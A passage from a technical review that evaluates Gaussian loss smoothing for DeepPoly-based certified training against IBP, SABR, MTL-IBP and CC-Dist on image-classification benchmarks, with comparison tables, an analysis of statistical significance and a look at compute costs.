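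The gain in certified accuracy from smoothing shows no clear trend from CNN3 to CNN5. In percentage points, it is smaller on CNN5 for both datasets. On MNIST, this is partly because CNN5 had less room for improvement. RGS reduced the number of uncertified MNIST images by 18% on CNN3 and 30% on CNN5. On CIFAR-10, the reductions were 7% and 4%. CNN5 is deeper than CNN3 and also has over 30 times as many weights, so these differences may not be due to depth alone.

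Mao and colleagues' results on CNN7, a much larger network, also suggest that the paradox depends on the radius. They trained CROWN-IBP without smoothing and averaged the results over three seeds. Its certified accuracy was higher than IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (56.69% vs. 55.32%) and on TinyImageNet (21.69% vs. 19.87%), but lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.49% vs. 34.99%).

### Comparison with the leading IBP-based methods

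IBP alone is a weak baseline by current standards. The leading methods combine IBP bounds with adversarial attacks, which weakens the constraints IBP puts on the network.

SABR runs a PGD attack to find an input with high loss, then computes IBP bounds over a small box around that input, with radius $\lambda\epsilon$ for some $\lambda$ below 1. TAPS cuts the network in two and uses IBP for the first part and PGD for the second. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box. MTL-IBP keeps the full box and mixes the two losses:

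$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

The table compares MTL-IBP with smoothed DeepPoly at small radii. CNN5-L is a wider version of CNN5.

| Network, dataset and radius | Natural, MTL-IBP | Natural, DeepPoly with RGS | Certified, MTL-IBP | Certified, DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5, MNIST, 0.1 | 98.74 | 98.97 | 96.25 | 97.15 |
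| CNN5-L, MNIST, 0.1 | 98.91 | 99.21 | 97.17 | 97.61 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.03 | 67.88 | 53.81 | 54.91 |
| CNN5-L, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.60 | 72.64 | 56.36 | 59.34 |
| CNN5, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.92 | 27.84 | 18.07 | 19.73 |

Smoothed DeepPoly leads on both measures in all five rows. It also beats SABR, which certifies 96.28% on MNIST and 52.11% on CIFAR-10 with CNN5, and STAPS, which certifies 96.05% on MNIST. For small radii, these results support Balauca and colleagues' claim that they surpass state-of-the-art methods on the same architecture in many settings.

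On CNN5, DeepPoly had higher certified accuracy than MTL-IBP only when trained with smoothing. Without it, DeepPoly was 0.30 points behind on MNIST and 0.65 behind on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues report no unsmoothed DeepPoly run for CNN5-L or TinyImageNet, so DeepPoly's leads there could come mainly from its tighter relaxation.

A better verifier could change the ranking only for CNN5 on CIFAR-10, where MTL-IBP's adversarial accuracy of 55.18% is slightly above smoothed DeepPoly's certified accuracy of 54.91%. It is unclear how smoothed DeepPoly's lead depends on network size, because from CNN5 to CNN5-L it grew from 1.10 to 2.98 points on CIFAR-10 but shrank from 0.90 to 0.44 points on MNIST.

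### Failure at large radii

Smoothed DeepPoly loses its advantage at large radii. The table shows CNN5 accuracies in percent. In the last row, DeepPoly training with RGS starts from the weights of the IBP-trained network in the first row.

| Method | Natural, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified, MNIST, 0.3 | Natural, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 94.95 | 87.71 | 41.05 | 29.12 |
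| SABR | 97.78 | 88.26 | 43.30 | 29.50 |
| MTL-IBP | 97.08 | 88.68 | 44.53 | 29.62 |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 95.79 | 87.04 | 40.10 | 25.25 |
| DeepPoly with RGS, from IBP weights | 95.47 | 88.69 | 41.66 | 29.25 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothed DeepPoly trained from random weights has a certified accuracy almost four percentage points lower than plain IBP. Starting from IBP weights closes nearly all of this gap, but the final network certifies only 13 more images than the IBP network it started from, and 37 fewer than MTL-IBP. On MNIST, smoothed DeepPoly started from IBP weights certifies 98 more images than IBP and ties with MTL-IBP.

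Balauca and colleagues take these gains as evidence that tight relaxations can still improve training at large radii. But the network in the last row was trained in two runs, and further training with IBP, or with DeepPoly but no smoothing, might have produced similar gains. There is also no unsmoothed DeepPoly run on CNN5 at these radii, so it isn't known whether RGS helped DeepPoly there.

Balauca and colleagues think the likely cause is that certification at large radii requires stronger regularisation than DeepPoly provides. IBP training regularises strongly because it can lower its loss only by keeping the intervals narrow in every layer, which severely restricts the weights. Mao and colleagues measure this effect by approximating the ReLU network locally by a linear one and dividing the width of the best possible output interval by the width of IBP's. They call this ratio propagation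 tightness. A value near 1 means that IBP's bounds are almost exact and the weights are heavily constrained.

Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the methods with the lowest propagation tightness had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, all methods had much higher tightness, and the method with the lowest tightness no longer had the highest certified accuracy. The best settings for MTL-IBP and SABR fit this pattern. As the radius rose from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best weight on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP rose from 0.01 to 0.5, and the best box ratio $\lambda$ in SABR rose from 0.1 to 0.7. These measurements support the view that large radii need strong regularisation, but they cover only training with IBP and related methods, not DeepPoly.

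Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, so certification becomes exponentially harder. Strong regularisation would then be needed to keep certification feasible, even if robustness itself does not require it.

The adversarial accuracies are evidence against part of this explanation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smoothed DeepPoly network has an adversarial accuracy of 25.93%, so no verifier could raise its certified accuracy to IBP's 29.12%. Difficulty in certifying the network accounts for at most 0.7 points of the 3.9-point deficit, and the rest is because the network is less robust. Unstable neurons could still contribute to this by making DeepPoly's bounds too loose to guide training.

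Poor optimisation is another possible explanation. Too little regularisation would normally raise natural accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 smoothed DeepPoly also has lower natural accuracy than IBP. Starting from IBP weights improved both measures, so better weights exist and training from random weights did not find them. Comparing the DeepPoly training losses of the networks started from IBP weights and from random weights, which Balauca and colleagues do not report, would help to decide between the explanations. If the network started from IBP weights has the lower loss, the optimiser failed to find a better solution. If it has the higher loss, a lower DeepPoly loss does not reliably give better accuracy at this radius, as the regularisation explanation implies.

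They also argue that a stronger L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, could not replace IBP's regularisation, because Mao and colleagues had already tuned the penalty for MTL-IBP. For IBP training at 8/255, even the weakest penalty that Mao and colleagues report lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%. But IBP already constrains those networks heavily, so an L1 penalty could affect DeepPoly training differently.

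Other alternatives to plain IBP also gain little at large radii. On CIFAR-10 with CNN7, MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.4 points at 2/255 but by only 0.13 at 8/255. De Palma believes ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, since networks built to limit how fast their output can change do better there.

### How reliable the differences are

A certified accuracy near 50%, measured on 10,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.5 points. When two networks are tested on the same images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies depends on how many images only one of them certifies. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six CNN7 networks certified each CIFAR-10 image at 2/255. All six certified 4,311 images, and none certified 2,350 others. Based on the full counts, two of these networks differ on about 1,500 images on average. If chance alone decided which network certified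 each of those images, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1500}\approx 39$ images, or 0.4 points.

By this measure, RGS's gain of 175 images on CNN5 for CIFAR-10 and the 110-image lead over MTL-IBP are both well beyond sampling error. PGPE's lead of 30 images over IBP on MNIST is not well beyond it, because each of the two CNN3 networks fails on about 850 images, and if they disagreed on only 400, the standard deviation of the difference would already be 20 images.

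Retraining with another seed adds further variation. Balauca and colleagues give one figure per setting in their accuracy tables, without repeated runs or error bars. The three-seed results of Mao and colleagues give some idea of the variation on CNN7. Depending on the method, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was 0.03 to 0.10 points on MNIST at 0.1 and 0.09 to 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

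With a standard deviation of 0.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. On CIFAR-10, the 1.10-point lead over MTL-IBP on CNN5 could therefore be due to chance, the 1.75-point gain from RGS probably is not, and the 2.98-point lead on CNN5-L almost certainly is not. The 1.20-point gain on MNIST is many times the variation seen there, although results may vary more on smaller networks than on CNN7.

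RGS improved DeepPoly in all five settings and CROWN-IBP in the one setting tested, and this consistency is further evidence that it helps. If RGS were equally likely to help or hurt, the probability of six improvements out of six would be 1 in 64.

The quality of the baselines is harder to judge. Balauca and colleagues tuned SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP extensively for each network and reported only the best results, but they used the same initial noise scale and population size for RGS everywhere. This difference in tuning should favour the baselines, especially if they tuned on the evaluation images, which De Palma describes as standard practice in earlier work.

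The training code can matter more than smoothing does. Mao and colleagues trained a five-layer network with the same hyperparameters in their own code and in an earlier implementation. IBP certified 92.88% with their code and 81.81% with the other, while MTL-IBP certified 92.49% with their code and 91.45% with the other. (They do not name the dataset, but the accuracies fit MNIST at radius 0.3.) One problem they found in earlier code was that some implementations changed the batch normalisation statistics (the batch mean and spread used to rescale a layer's values) partway through an update, so parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks.

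In a separate count on MNIST at radius 0.3, their five-layer networks left 771 images uncertified with IBP and 746 with MTL-IBP, for certified accuracies of 92.3% and 92.5%. Balauca and colleagues report 87.7% and 88.7% for CNN5 in the same setting. The two architectures may differ in width, and Balauca and colleagues list no batch normalisation layers for CNN5. Even so, the gap of about four points between versions of the same baseline is larger than most of the gains from smoothing. Better code might raise smoothed DeepPoly's accuracy just as much, but this has not been tested.

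The settings for unsmoothed DeepPoly may not be the best either. Balauca and colleagues started Adam at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a tenth of the rate Mao and colleagues used. They also trained at the test radius, whereas Mao and colleagues, on MNIST, trained at a radius of 0.2 and tested at 0.1. A higher learning rate or a larger training radius could widen or narrow the gap between smoothed and unsmoothed training.

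Comparing methods at a single setting each can also mislead, because certified training trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched for each method's Pareto front, the configurations for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. For most methods, they found configurations that beat the published ones on both measures. Smoothed DeepPoly beats MTL-IBP on both measures at small radii, but a similar search might find an MTL-IBP configuration that closes the gap.

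### CNN7 and later results

Balauca and colleagues did not train smoothed DeepPoly on CNN7 because it would take too much compute. They expect RGS to help on CNN7 too, but the best published accuracies come from CNN7 trained without smoothing. The table compares those accuracies with the best smoothed result in each setting, in percent. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are averages over six runs, and the others are from single runs.

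| Method | Network | Natural, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified, TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CNN7 | 67.49 | 55.99 | 35.28 | 19.82 |
| SABR | CNN7 | 77.86 | 63.61 | 35.34 | 20.96 |
| STAPS | CNN7 | 77.05 | 64.21 | 35.11 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | CNN7 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| CC-IBP | CNN7 | 79.83 | 63.51 | 34.89 | 26.45 |
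| CC-Dist | CNN7 | 81.59 | 64.43 | 35.05 | 27.61 |
| DeepPoly with RGS | CNN5-L or CNN5 | 72.64 | 59.34 | 29.25 | 19.73 |

(For MTL-IBP on CNN7 at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues give a certified accuracy of 63.24% and an adversarial accuracy of 64.41%. This looks like a copying error, since 63.24% is the figure from the original MTL-IBP paper and 64.41% is the certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues measured.)

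On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly on CNN5-L has a certified accuracy 3.4 points higher than IBP on CNN7 and 5.1 points lower than MTL-IBP on CNN7. CNN5-L has less than a tenth as many weights as CNN7. On TinyImageNet, smoothed DeepPoly on CNN5 does about as well as IBP on CNN7 and trails MTL-IBP by 8 points. On MNIST at 0.1, its best result is 97.61%, compared with 98.26% for IBP on CNN7.

Training the larger network with MTL-IBP also takes much less compute than training the smaller one with smoothed DeepPoly. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in about 10 hours on one L4 GPU, and certification took another 75 hours. Training CNN5 with smoothed DeepPoly takes about 352 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU and gives a certified accuracy 9.5 points lower. For a fixed compute budget, MTL-IBP is therefore clearly the better choice unless the deployed network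 has to be small, in which case smoothed DeepPoly is worth considering.

CC-Dist, which De Palma introduced in February 2026, leaves IBP's bounds in place and improves the network with the help of a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7. The student, also a CNN7, trains on CC-IBP, which resembles MTL-IBP but mixes the logit differences instead of the losses. An extra term in the loss penalises the distance between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's:

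$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}^\epsilon(x)}\big\|h(x')-h_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

This maximum is also intractable, so De Palma approximates it by combining the student's activations under attack with their IBP bounds, in the same proportions as in the main loss.

The teacher is accurate, but the verifier can certify very few of its predictions. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one teacher had a natural accuracy of 88.23%, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For its student, the verifier certified 64.4% of the same images. Over six runs, distillation raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% at 2/255 and from 26.45% to 27.61% on TinyImageNet. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. At 8/255, the change from 34.89% to 35.05% is well within the error.

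De Palma used a different complete verifier, OVAL, but this hardly affects the comparison with MTL-IBP. When Mao and colleagues ran OVAL and MN-BaB on the same CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the verifiers gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is about the same as the best MTL-IBP result, and its main advantage is that its natural accuracy is almost three points higher.

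De Palma cites Gaussian loss smoothing as an attempt to overcome the optimisation problems of tight relaxations, but still describes IBP as the method of choice for certified training. Mao and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the smoothing paper, likewise call IBP the most effective relaxation for training. No other group appears to have replicated the smoothing results or extended them to CNN7.
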